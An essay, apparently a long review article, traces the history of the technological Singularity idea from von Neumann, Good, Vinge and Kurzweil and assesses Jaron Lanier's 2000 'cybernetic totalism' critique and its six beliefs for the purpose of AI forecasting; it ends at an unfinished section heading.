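# Cybernetic totalism and the Singularity as a quasi-religious belief: the critique and what it is worth to AI forecasting

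## Where the idea of the Singularity came from

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence changes human life so much that nobody living before it can foresee what follows. The idea took shape among mathematicians and computer scientists between the 1950s and the 1990s. Its defenders treat it as a forecast. They argue that computing power has grown steadily for decades, that machines will eventually do the work of the people who design them, and that large consequences will follow. Its critics see it as an old hope of deliverance from death and toil, or an old dread of the end of the world, expressed in engineering terms. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made an early version of this criticism in 2000, when he gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six linked beliefs about information, people and computers.

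Both sides have been impolite in this dispute. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer named two smart people whose beliefs he found preposterous: the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already complained about people who dismiss the subject as "geek religion" without learning any of its theses.

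### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Most histories of the idea start with John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the basic design of the modern computer. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people could no longer live in the way they were used to. Von Neumann never wrote about the idea. The wording is probably Ulam's, because he puts the preceding remark in quotation marks but not this one. The remark does not mention thinking machines.

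The idea that technological progress accelerates was already old by then. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction as his guide to technological progress. Adams later extended his law to thought and expected the curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The idea that machines would outgrow their makers was also familiar. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines, once they could think, to outstrip people quickly and at some stage to take control.

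Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes under Turing during the war, supplied a mechanism. In 1962 he guessed that a computer able to design a better computer would arrive by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, gives his fullest statement of the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often drop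 the proviso. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also opened the article by declaring that human survival depends on building it early, so the article contains a doctrine of rescue as well as a short deductive argument.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its name. By his own account, printed in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing a future that nobody can see into to the centre of a black hole. He also noticed the resemblance to religion that critics would later hold against him. In the afterword to a 1986 novel, he called it an ironic accident of the calendar that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with objective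 evidence of a singularity. The science writer Adam Becker tells the story in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025).

Vinge (1993) turned the image into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that is "awake", a large network that wakes up, a very close coupling of people with computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Progress would then speed up, because the new minds would drive it and would create still better minds. He thought no one could stop this, because automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban would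 only ensure that someone else got there first.

Vinge relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec for the hardware trend. Moravec had compared the raw power of computers with that of the brain, and most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted his estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. Vinge told readers what to expect if this minority was right: hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up.

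Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text-recognition software and electronic synthesizers, brought the idea to a mass audience. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He followed it with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sets out the theory most compactly. He expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. He places both dates in a six-epoch history of the cosmos and calls the last epoch "The Universe Wakes Up".

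### Three ideas with one name

By 2007 the word had so many meanings that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools. The first, *accelerating change*, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so change keeps getting faster. In its strong version, the change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The second, *intelligence explosion*, is about the loop that Good described. The third, Vinge's *event horizon*, holds that people cannot predict what minds smarter than theirs will do, so forecasting stops working once such minds exist.

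Accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which people cannot predict could each occur without the others. If chips, batteries and gene sequencing kept improving at a compounding rate for a century while people did all the designing, that would be accelerating change without an explosion, which is roughly what Vinge took von Neumann to have meant. An explosion doesn't require such a trend. The Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, expected an explosion but suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would need new insight and would not be solved by faster chips. That insight could come after decades of stagnation. A horizon could arise from a single machine slightly cleverer than any person, even if that machine were bad at building its successor.

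Kurzweil holds two of the three ideas. He expects acceleration and self-improving machines, but he thinks people can already make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. This view has some merit, since a person who cannot predict a single move of a strong chess program can still predict that it will win. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms of the three ideas contradict each other. Anyone who extends today's rate of chip improvement to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that the future stays predictable and that designers thinking at electronic speed would not change the doubling time.

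The explosion is the one with a proper argument behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is that, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

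Each premise includes the condition that no "defeater", such as a war or a decision to stop, intervenes. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a sceptic has to say which premise is false.

The third seems the most open to doubt. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only a little better, and the next gain may be smaller still. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on whether each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.8, the gains add up to five times the first one (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on) and the process dies out. If it is above one, the process runs until it meets a physical limit. Whether the average is above one is an empirical matter that Good's definition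 does not settle. The average may also differ between parts of the loop, so *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, treats better software, better chip technology and greater chip production as separate feedback loops with different delays.

Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Suppose that machine designers run on the computers they design and need two years of their own working time to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ... adds up to four, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but this version best fits the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Kurzweil's exponential curve doesn't fit that meaning because, as he acknowledges, it has a finite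 value on every date, however steep it gets.

### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

The accelerating-change school relies most on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year; ten years later he revised this to every two years. The law is an observation about an industry, and it covered both a rising transistor count and a falling cost per transistor. Between 1971 and 2014 the count grew about two-million-fold. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley and a director of Intel, told Becker that cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations, while the total number in a package still grows exponentially because manufacturers now stack transistors. Transistors have little room left to shrink, since a silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across.

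Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. His own law is broader and covers any evolutionary process, biological or technological. He argues that such a process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. Progress starts slowly, rises steeply, then flattens as the method exhausts its potential and a new paradigm takes over. He claims that the succession of S-curves is exponential overall.

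His best evidence is a plot of the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

A small model goes with the plot. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost and *W* the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *C*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*V*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *C*₁*C*₂*W*, whose solution is an exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up learning, the result is a double exponential. (The formula he prints for that case has *t* squared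 in the exponent, which is slower, but his equations do yield the double exponential.)

The result depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. Economists at Stanford and MIT found in 2020 that keeping Moore's law on course took about eighteen times as much research effort as it had in 1971. Becker calls this diminishing returns, and for research effort he is right. But Kurzweil's law counts growing investment among the causes of exponential growth, so the need for more investment every year does not yet contradict it. It does mean that the growth will last only as long as somebody is able and willing to fund it.

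Kurzweil's argument is weaker when he extends the curve back to the first cells, where he relies on lists of milestones. These crowd together towards the present, and *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes this to people remembering recent history in more detail. Becker notes that Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, germ theory and the railway, and its biological milestones mostly lead up to humans.

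The objection is strong against the milestone chart, because somebody has to choose its points, but it does not apply to the price of computing, which anyone can measure.

### Performing a task, having a mind, moving a mind

Kurzweil's forecast also draws on two views about the mind.

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, in which the brain takes in information and transforms it step by step, as a program does. A shopper who adds 17 and 25 in her head follows a procedure, and so does a pocket calculator. A computationalist holds that recognising a face or planning a holiday also follows a procedure, though a far more complicated one. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

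Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of what it does. For example, injury causes pain, and pain makes the sufferer wince and want it to stop. For a functionalist, any state that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon, so a machine could be in pain. A functionalist need not be a computationalist, since the role might require a process that no computer can run.

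Three claims about machines are easy to confuse. The first is that a machine can perform a task, such as designing a chip. The second is that the machine has a mind, so that it understands what it is doing or feels something. The third is that a human mind can move into a machine, which is called uploading. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways of trying this, by replacing the brain part by part or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. The philosopher John Searle argues that even a perfect emulation of a brain might lack a mind. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but he also shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require settling this question. It works if intelligence is measured purely by behaviour, since a machine that produces superintelligent results will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

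Kurzweil's plans for his father, a conductor who died in 1970, involve all three claims. He has kept fifty boxes of letters, music and bills, and he expects a future AI to combine them with DNA and other people's memories into a program that talks as his father did. Whether the program could talk that way is a question about performance, whether it would feel anything is a question about minds, and whether it would be his father is a question about identity. Kurzweil approaches the question of identity through "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern that could persist in another material. He grants that one can argue philosophically that the re-creation would not be his father, but he says it would be more like his father than his father himself would be if he had lived.

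## The six beliefs Lanier called cybernetic totalism

In the autumn of 2000, Jaron Lanier listed and attacked six beliefs in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier 2000). One of them is that a person is a pattern, and Kurzweil's hope for his father's return depends on it. Lanier had coined the term "virtual reality" and founded the first company that tried to build it, and many of the people he was attacking were his friends. He addressed them on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists publish essays and answer one another. He called the essay half a manifesto because a full one would also have described the computer culture he liked. He wrote that he was more delighted than ever to be working in computer science.

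The beliefs, in his order and shortened, are these:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is an unimportant side effect.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will speed up the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
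6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and life and matter will become as changeable as software. This will happen very soon, perhaps around 2020, when computers overwhelm people. Being human after that will be impossible, or very different from anything we know.

Lanier called the list a partial roster and did not claim that all his opponents held every item. Dan Fabulich (2000), writing on the Extropians' mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change, praised the essay as a really excellent summary of the phenomenon but predicted that the name "cybernetic totalism" would never catch on.

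### A good metaphor and the only metaphor

The word "cybernetic" comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared steering a ship to the way feedback devices such as thermostats regulate machines. Lanier considers this one of the most powerful metaphors ever proposed. He objects to people who treat it as the only one, not to cybernetics as a science. He writes that this difference in attitude separates humble science from dogmatic religion.

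Lanier describes the mistake as confusing a viable perspective with a superior one. People can learn something by thinking of a person as a gene's way of propagating itself, as the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested. But the anthropologist Steve Barnett pointed out that one could just as reasonably call a person excrement's way of making more excrement. Many such descriptions are available, so one that works isn't necessarily the best. Lanier also thinks this mistake makes people incurious. Those who see culture as a population of "memes", ideas that compete for space in brains as viruses compete for hosts, can stop paying attention to what a particular song or custom means in a particular place.

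Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay for The American Prospect, considered this its most distinctive point. He noticed that nearly everyone who replied had skipped it and argued with Lanier about practical matters.

Lanier's direct arguments against the belief in information as the ultimate description are weaker than his distinction. He says that a computational model can't be the sole favoured model of anything, because nobody can build even a computer that conforms to one. Real computers break, sometimes for reasons that nobody can work out. But failing to build a perfect machine from a theory doesn't show that another theory describes the world better. Mechanics, for example, is still the best account of why bridges sag. The historian of technology George Dyson went further in his reply on Edge, part of which McCarty (2000) passed on to a discussion group for humanities scholars in *cybernetic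 totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. He thought that lousy code was bringing the digital universe to life, because it pushes computing towards the fault-tolerant methods that had worked so well in molecular biology.

Lanier's better argument is that what counts as a computer depends on context. He doubts that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater, since a box of warm electronics is a computer only to people who know what to do with it. He grants that disputes at this level depend partly on taste and faith.

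### When a machine passes the Turing test

Lanier attacks the belief that people are only patterns by questioning artificial intelligence, which he thinks every totalist fantasy relies on. Before computers can design their own successors, someone has to write the program that starts the process, and in 2000 he saw no evidence that people could. He traces the idea that people might be able to write such a program to what he regards as a mistake by Alan Turing.

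In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a machine and has to say which is which. Lanier reverses the usual reading of the result:

1. A machine passes if the judge can't distinguish it from a person.
2. A gap between two things can close from either side. The machine may have become more intelligent, or the person may have become less so.
3. A pass doesn't show which of these happened.
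4. People lower themselves to suit machines every day.
5. So nobody can know that an apparent artificial intelligence is anything more than bad software that people have agreed to put up with.

Lanier uses credit scores as an example of people making themselves stupid to make software seem smart. He says Americans borrow money they don't need because the simple programs that rate them give better ratings to people with a record of borrowing. Americans kept trusting these ratings, he adds, through an epidemic of personal bankruptcies in a time of great prosperity.

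The example doesn't quite fit, because a borrower who games a credit score is being rather shrewd. She has changed her behaviour to suit a machine without becoming any less intelligent.

Brooks (2002), an MIT roboticist and one of Lanier's opponents, gives better evidence for the fourth step in *Flesh and Machines*, where he describes people responding to machines as they would to other people. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, turned a user's sentences into a therapist's questions by simple substitution, and some people poured out their hearts to it for hours. Jim Lynch, a hard-nosed engineer, had designed the electronics of a robot doll. When the doll cried for its bottle in his office, he went out to look for one, although he could have switched it off.

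As Brooks pointed out, the conclusion still doesn't follow. A second possible explanation for a pass is a reason for caution about what the pass proves, but the machine may still have improved, and other evidence can settle whether it has. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, did not lower his game to accommodate IBM's Deep Blue when it beat him in 1997. Lanier's reversal has force when the only measure is someone's impression of a conversation, but very little when a machine must win a game or prove a theorem.

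Lanier also credits Turing with the view that a machine that passes the Turing test has the moral status of a person. Brooks attributes a more modest claim to Turing, that fooling people into thinking a machine is human would be a good test of its intelligence. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, added that the annual contest Lanier had in mind restricted the topics of conversation, and that no machine had yet passed the unrestricted test.

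### AI as a belief system

Lanier's best-known claim is that AI is better understood as a belief system than as a technology. He blames that belief system directly for the features in Microsoft Word and PowerPoint that guessed what the user wanted to type. Almost everyone he asked hated them, and he never met a Microsoft engineer who could switch them off completely on his computer. He thinks people preoccupied with the future forgive obvious faults in present software. AI also returns under a new name for each generation of programmers, as "expert systems" and then as "intelligent agents".

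This argument is about the effects of a belief, as Lanier recognizes. He writes that the more sophisticated way to read him is as saying that there is a practical advantage in not believing in AI, because believers are more likely to put up with bad software. That may be sound advice for a designer, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false, since a true belief can have bad effects. Something can also be both a "belief system" and a "technology". A feature that guesses is a technology whether it guesses well or badly, and regardless of how much faith its designers had in it.

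### The circle of empathy

On subjective experience, Lanier asks readers to imagine that each person draws a circle around themselves. Inside it are the things that person thinks deserve empathy, rights and treatment as approximate equals. Roughly, liberals want to widen the circle and conservatives want to narrow it. Cybernetic totalists want to include computers, now or eventually.

Lanier had often argued about this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He recalls that his opponent would typically say experience is an illusion, which arises because one part of the human machine has to model the rest. Lanier would answer that an illusion is itself an experience, so calling experience an illusion doesn't get rid of it.

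That is a good answer to anyone who says that experience doesn't exist, but it isn't clear that Dennett said so. In a passage from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that Blume quotes, Dennett starts from the premise that "we human beings are conscious" and infers that robots might some day be conscious too, because people are a sort of robot that natural selection has designed. This is a theory of what produces consciousness. Under the third belief, Lanier lumps such theories together with the claim that there is nothing to explain.

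Lanier compares attempts to prove that computers could have experience with the old proofs of God's existence, and he doesn't try to prove that computers lack it. He predicts that a new Kant will one day show that the search for a proof is futile, and he asks readers to pretend that this has already happened. Without a proof, everyone must still decide where to draw the circle of empathy, so everyone, including Lanier, relies partly on faith. He leaves computers outside the circle for practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but says that his choice ultimately rests on his own particular faith.

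Lanier admits that nobody can place the circle of empathy without faith. This weakens his criticism, because if he is right, having faith doesn't set the totalists apart from their critics. The totalists may still be dogmatic about their faith, and Lanier does complain that most of his colleagues regard the argument about computer sentience as over.

The word "faith" probably also makes the choice sound freer than it is. Brooks finds that people's respect for each kind of animal roughly follows how similar its emotions and body are to their own. A homeowner can buy a trap that breaks a mouse's neck, but one who microwaved mice alive would face criminal charges. Zoos have changed how they keep chimpanzees. These judgments are not very consistent, but people do give reasons for how much respect they think an animal deserves, and they sometimes change their minds.

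Kurzweil said that he, like Lanier, rejects the dismissal of subjective experience, one of the beliefs on Lanier's list. He argued that no instrument could detect consciousness unless its makers had built philosophical assumptions into it, so one can construct a complete and consistent scientific picture of the world that leaves consciousness out. He didn't conclude that consciousness is unreal. He called it the most important ontological question, because a world that nobody experienced might as well not exist, and he thought the limits of measurement left an essential role for philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion".

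Kurzweil and Lanier disagree about whether machines belong inside the circle of empathy. Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would include neurons, which he said computers could already emulate in great detail, either singly or in substantial clusters. If so, where between one neuron and a whole brain would Lanier draw the line? Brooks had made the same complaint in a comment on Edge, which Kurzweil quotes, by calling Lanier "a closet Searlean". The label only partly fits, because John Searle has a theory that silicon can't do what neurons do to produce a mind, whereas Lanier says openly that he has chosen to leave computers out. But that choice doesn't answer Kurzweil's question.

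### Darwin, Moore's law and the cataclysm

Lanier thinks Darwin is on the list because nobody knows how to write a program clever enough to design its successors, but perhaps such a program can evolve. He accepts that evolution produced people but doubts that it explains everything they do. He writes that evolution is brilliant at optimising but stupid at strategising. It made marvellous feet, fins and claws but never a wheel, although a creature could use one in plenty of environments. A blind process that works by small improvements has great trouble leaving a design that no small change can improve. People did invent the wheel, so rational thought may do something that Darwin's theory doesn't describe, even if natural selection first gave rise to it. Lanier had also taken part in attempts to breed software by mutation and selection. More than a decade of this work had produced some impressive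 isolated results but had not improved software in general.

Kurzweil replied that small wheel-like structures do exist at the level of proteins, that wheels aren't much use without roads, and that evolution did create a species that built both. But he agreed with Lanier that a huge evolutionary program left to itself would get stuck, and he expected the software of intelligence to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, region by region.

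Lanier has a further objection to the idea that evolution is heading towards something higher than people. He argues that people would have to judge what counts as higher by human standards, and he cites dog shows as evidence that their judgement is unreliable. He sides with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that if evolution has a direction at all, it is towards greater diversity.

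Lanier objects to the fifth belief on the grounds that hardware improves exponentially while software hardly improves. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he argues more generally that computers can get bigger and faster without computer science improving at the same rate.

Lanier is less dismissive of the sixth belief than his vocabulary suggests. He writes that he too expects technology to bring "huge and sudden changes in the near future", but he denies that it will act by itself. In his view, tiny self-copying robots, the part of the scenario that most frightened people at the time, would run old software, evolve as slowly as natural organisms do, or depend on people to do anything new. Humans would be in control in each case, for better or worse. His own fear was that if software stayed bad, near-immortality would be expensive, and the very rich might buy it and become almost a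 separate species. Kurzweil answered that the price of such technologies falls until they are nearly free.

Kurzweil also corrected the date. He expected a thousand dollars' worth of hardware to match the brain by 2020, but the Singularity to come later, perhaps in 2040 or 2050. So Kurzweil, the most prominent of the prophets Lanier names, did not hold the sixth belief as Lanier stated it.

### Whether the sixth belief follows from the others

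The first five beliefs on Lanier's list are neither sufficient nor necessary for accepting the sixth, the cataclysm, although he implies that they are both. He writes that the eschatologies (doctrines about the end of human history) of Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler follow "directly and, it would seem, inevitably" from the world view of Dawkins and Dennett. He also says that the first five beliefs must precede acceptance of the sixth.

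None of the first four beliefs concerns the rate of progress. Someone could hold that people are patterns of information and that natural selection explains all creativity, and still expect machines to need ten thousand years to catch up. Only the belief about Moore's law concerns speed, so any urgency has to come from it. A few lines after "inevitably", Lanier suggests that the prophets have confused ideal computers with real ones. If so, the conclusion depends on a further premise, that real computers will do what ideal ones could.

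Dennett is hard to classify. Blume calls him the closest thing the movement had to a Marx, because he joined Darwin's theory to the theory of computation. But Lanier wondered in the essay what Dennett thought of the sixth belief, and couldn't imagine so elegant a theorist discussing whether tiny robots would take over the planet. Edge's list for 2000 names thirteen people who replied, including Dennett and the physicists Lee Smolin, Freeman Dyson and Philip Anderson. Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), in a mailing-list post about the exchange, quotes Dennett as telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism". Du Pasquier also reports that Dennett, in the same reply, called it a foolish technocratic fantasy to expect that repairing cells would soon make people physically immortal, because the idea badly underestimates how complex life is.

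If that second-hand report is right, a person can accept most of the early list and reject a central part of the sixth belief. The report shows less about AI, because cell repair is a problem in biology, and someone who thinks it hopeless for now can still expect very capable machines. In the part of the reply that McCarty reproduces, Dennett left the question of capability open and pressed Lanier to say whether the totalists were hopelessly wrong, because what they dream of is impossible, or dangerous, because they might succeed. He found one coherent way to combine the two charges, in which the totalists are wrong but people who take them seriously will end up building something else, which is evil. He thought this was the best reading of the manifesto.

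Dennett came close to that position himself at the end of his life. *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his warning that AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who pass for real online. He likened them to counterfeit money, which undermines the trust a society depends on. Dennett had called human beings a sort of robot, but he still called these programs fakes. So believing that people are machines doesn't require anyone to accept every convincing machine as a person.

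Brooks is a plainer example of someone who accepts that people are machines but keeps his distance from the creed. He regards himself, his children and everyone he meets as machines, big bags of skin full of biomolecules, though he admits that he doesn't treat his children that way. Yet he lists "extropianism" and "technofuturism" among the beliefs that share the dogmatic aspects of religion.

For forecasting, it matters more whether the early beliefs are necessary. A forecaster might predict only that machines will do most intellectual work at least as well as people by some date. This prediction leaves out the merger of biology with computing and the transformation of matter, which make up much of the sixth belief. It is less clear how much of the rest of the list the prediction requires.

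She only needs information processing to be a useful description of intellectual work, and Lanier already grants that it is a good metaphor for that. She doesn't need information to be the ultimate description of reality.

The forecaster doesn't need people to be patterns, either. Brooks remarks that birds and aeroplanes both fly, although aeroplanes neither flap their wings nor burn sugar in muscles. A machine might likewise do a mathematician's work without being the same kind of thing as a mathematician. Still, views about human nature have some bearing on forecasts. If people are machines, then at least one kind of machine already does everything people can do, so the forecaster knows that a machine with human abilities is physically possible. Some arguments that people aren't machines would also, if correct, limit what computers can do. Roger Penrose's argument starts from Kurt Gödel's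 theorem that any consistent set of axioms for mathematics leaves some truths unprovable. A computer works within the axioms it has been given, so there are truths it can't prove. Penrose holds that human mathematicians don't share this limit and so aren't computers. Brooks thinks this is a plain mistake, because proving many theorems doesn't show that mathematicians can prove the ones a computer would miss.

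If Penrose were right, the forecast would fail for some tasks. So the forecaster has to assume that none of the work in question depends on something in people that machines can't have. Someone who believes in an immortal soul can assume that too, as long as they don't think work such as designing chips requires a soul.

The belief about experience is the one forecasters can most easily do without. Kurzweil rejects it and still makes forecasts. David Chalmers is even further from it. Brooks describes him as holding that consciousness may rest on a fundamental property of the universe that nobody has yet observed directly, comparable to the spin or charm of a particle. Yet Chalmers also thinks people should take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

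Neither Kurzweil nor Lanier counted on Darwinian evolution to produce software, and AI has since developed mostly by another route. The large language models of the 2020s came from gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors, and only marginally from mutation and selection. Evolution does enter Kurzweil's forecast through his law of accelerating returns, but a forecaster who works from measured prices and test results can leave that law out.

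Anyone who predicts highly capable AI must hold some version of the fifth belief, though it need not involve Moore's law. They must think that something, whether faster chips, better methods or more money, will keep improving what machines can do, and if they name a date, they must have an idea of how fast.

This leaves the manifesto with two largely independent arguments. The first four beliefs concern how people should think of themselves, and the last two concern whether real software will get good enough. Lanier hoped readers would judge his point about real and ideal computers separately from his "admittedly provocative positions on the first five points". He drew the line slightly too late, since his objection to the fifth belief is much of the engineering argument. But the two arguments do need separate judgments, because rejecting Lanier's view of consciousness doesn't answer his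 argument about software, and accepting it doesn't show what machines will be able to do by 2030.

The beliefs about persons and experience do matter to the hope of escaping death by transferring the brain into a machine. Lanier observes that enthusiasts such as Moravec hold this hope, in a separate critique of machine intelligence excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier vs. Machine Intelligence*. "If we can become machines we don't have to die," he writes, but only if we believe that machines can be conscious. An upload that performed perfectly but felt nothing would fulfil a capability forecast but be no use to the person who had hoped to survive.

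### What Lanier kept and what he dropped

Ten years later Lanier returned to the subject in his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, which The Fortnightly Review's *The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations* (2010) called a scream of protest against old friends. By then he had many more opponents. In a passage that *It's like poetry, they rhyme* quotes, he calls them "cybernetic totalists" or "digital Maoists", and includes the open-culture movement, the Linux community and people who take the AI approach to computer science. He now objected mainly to how they treated authorship. He complained that websites broke up individuals' work into anonymous fragments and presented them as if they had fallen from the sky. This extends his old complaint about memes, that people who see only patterns stop seeing who made a thing and why. But a critique of how the internet treats writers and musicians doesn't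 help predict when anything will happen, and the digital Maoists needn't have believed in a Singularity.

Lanier kept the Turing-test reversal unchanged in his later writing. In August 2010 he argued in the New York Times that most of what is called AI is simply a technological achievement. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010) summarises the piece as saying that people who call such programs intelligent diminish what they mean by intelligence. He also kept the claim about belief systems, and later wrote the article "AI Is an Ideology, Not a Technology" with the economist Glen Weyl, a frequent co-author.

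His New Yorker essay "There Is No A.I." (2023) applied the same idea to large language models. Lanier proposed that people think of such a program as a form of social collaboration, something like an encyclopaedia that statistically combines many people's work. The people whose writing went into it would then deserve recognition, and perhaps payment. The essay left out much of the material from 2000, including the quarrel with Darwinism and the tiny robots. It also dropped the emphasis on software too brittle to do anything impressive, since Lanier took for granted that the programs work. He objects to describing them as minds or creatures. He may well be right about that, and the contributors may well deserve to be paid, but neither point limits what the programs can learn to do.

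## Whether software would hold machines back: Lanier against Kurzweil

Lanier's engineering argument is about computers as people actually build them, so anyone can compare it with what happened afterwards. Lanier never set it out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Hardware improves exponentially.
2. Software doesn't, because it is brittle, because old code locks in the people who come later, and because its costs grow faster than its size.
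3. Machines can design their own successors only if they run very good software.
4. Faster hardware will not fix the software.
5. So superintelligent machines will not arrive on the schedule that hardware trends suggest.

Lanier and Kurzweil both accepted the first premise, that hardware would keep getting faster. Lanier thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years (twenty doublings, one every year and a half). He didn't think it irrational to wonder whether such a machine could do whatever his brain did.

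The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Lanier called software brittle, meaning that it "breaks before it bends". A program with one wrong character may not run at all, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt still carries traffic. Brittleness leads to lock-in because programs rely on one another's exact behaviour, so anyone who replaces an old one has to change everything that depends on it. Lanier had hated the operating system UNIX in the 1970s, and in 2000 he watched investors get excited about it again under the name of Linux.

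He illustrated the growing workload with his laptop. Ten years earlier, a program had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. On his new laptop, which was far faster in every respect, the same job ran overnight. This is partly because doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. If a program compares every file with every other, twice as many files need about four times as many comparisons, so a computer that is twice as fast still takes twice as long. After three rounds of doubling both the files and the speed, a one-hour job takes eight hours. Components also improve at different rates. Here, disks had grown faster than the connections through which the computer read them, so data queued up.

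Lanier also blamed programmers, who take shortcuts that make the code harder for the next person to work on. Moore's law makes this worse by rushing them. He thought many of these failings might appear even if the programmers weren't human.

Some of Lanier's colleagues answered by imagining a neural network running on Linux that would grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that, in every known example, a layer of a system that can change fast can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He suspected that this trade-off was inherent, though he left open whether software is unwieldy by nature or because of human error. He said only that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", an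 easily missed exception that turned out to matter.

Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, maintaining computers would occupy almost every living person. He called this "a planet of helpdesks", and said it would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means. He saw the beginnings of it in biotechnology, where each company designed its database as though the rest of the world would conform to it, and sleep-deprived researchers carried data between them.

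### Dinosaurs, Mars probes and the end of work

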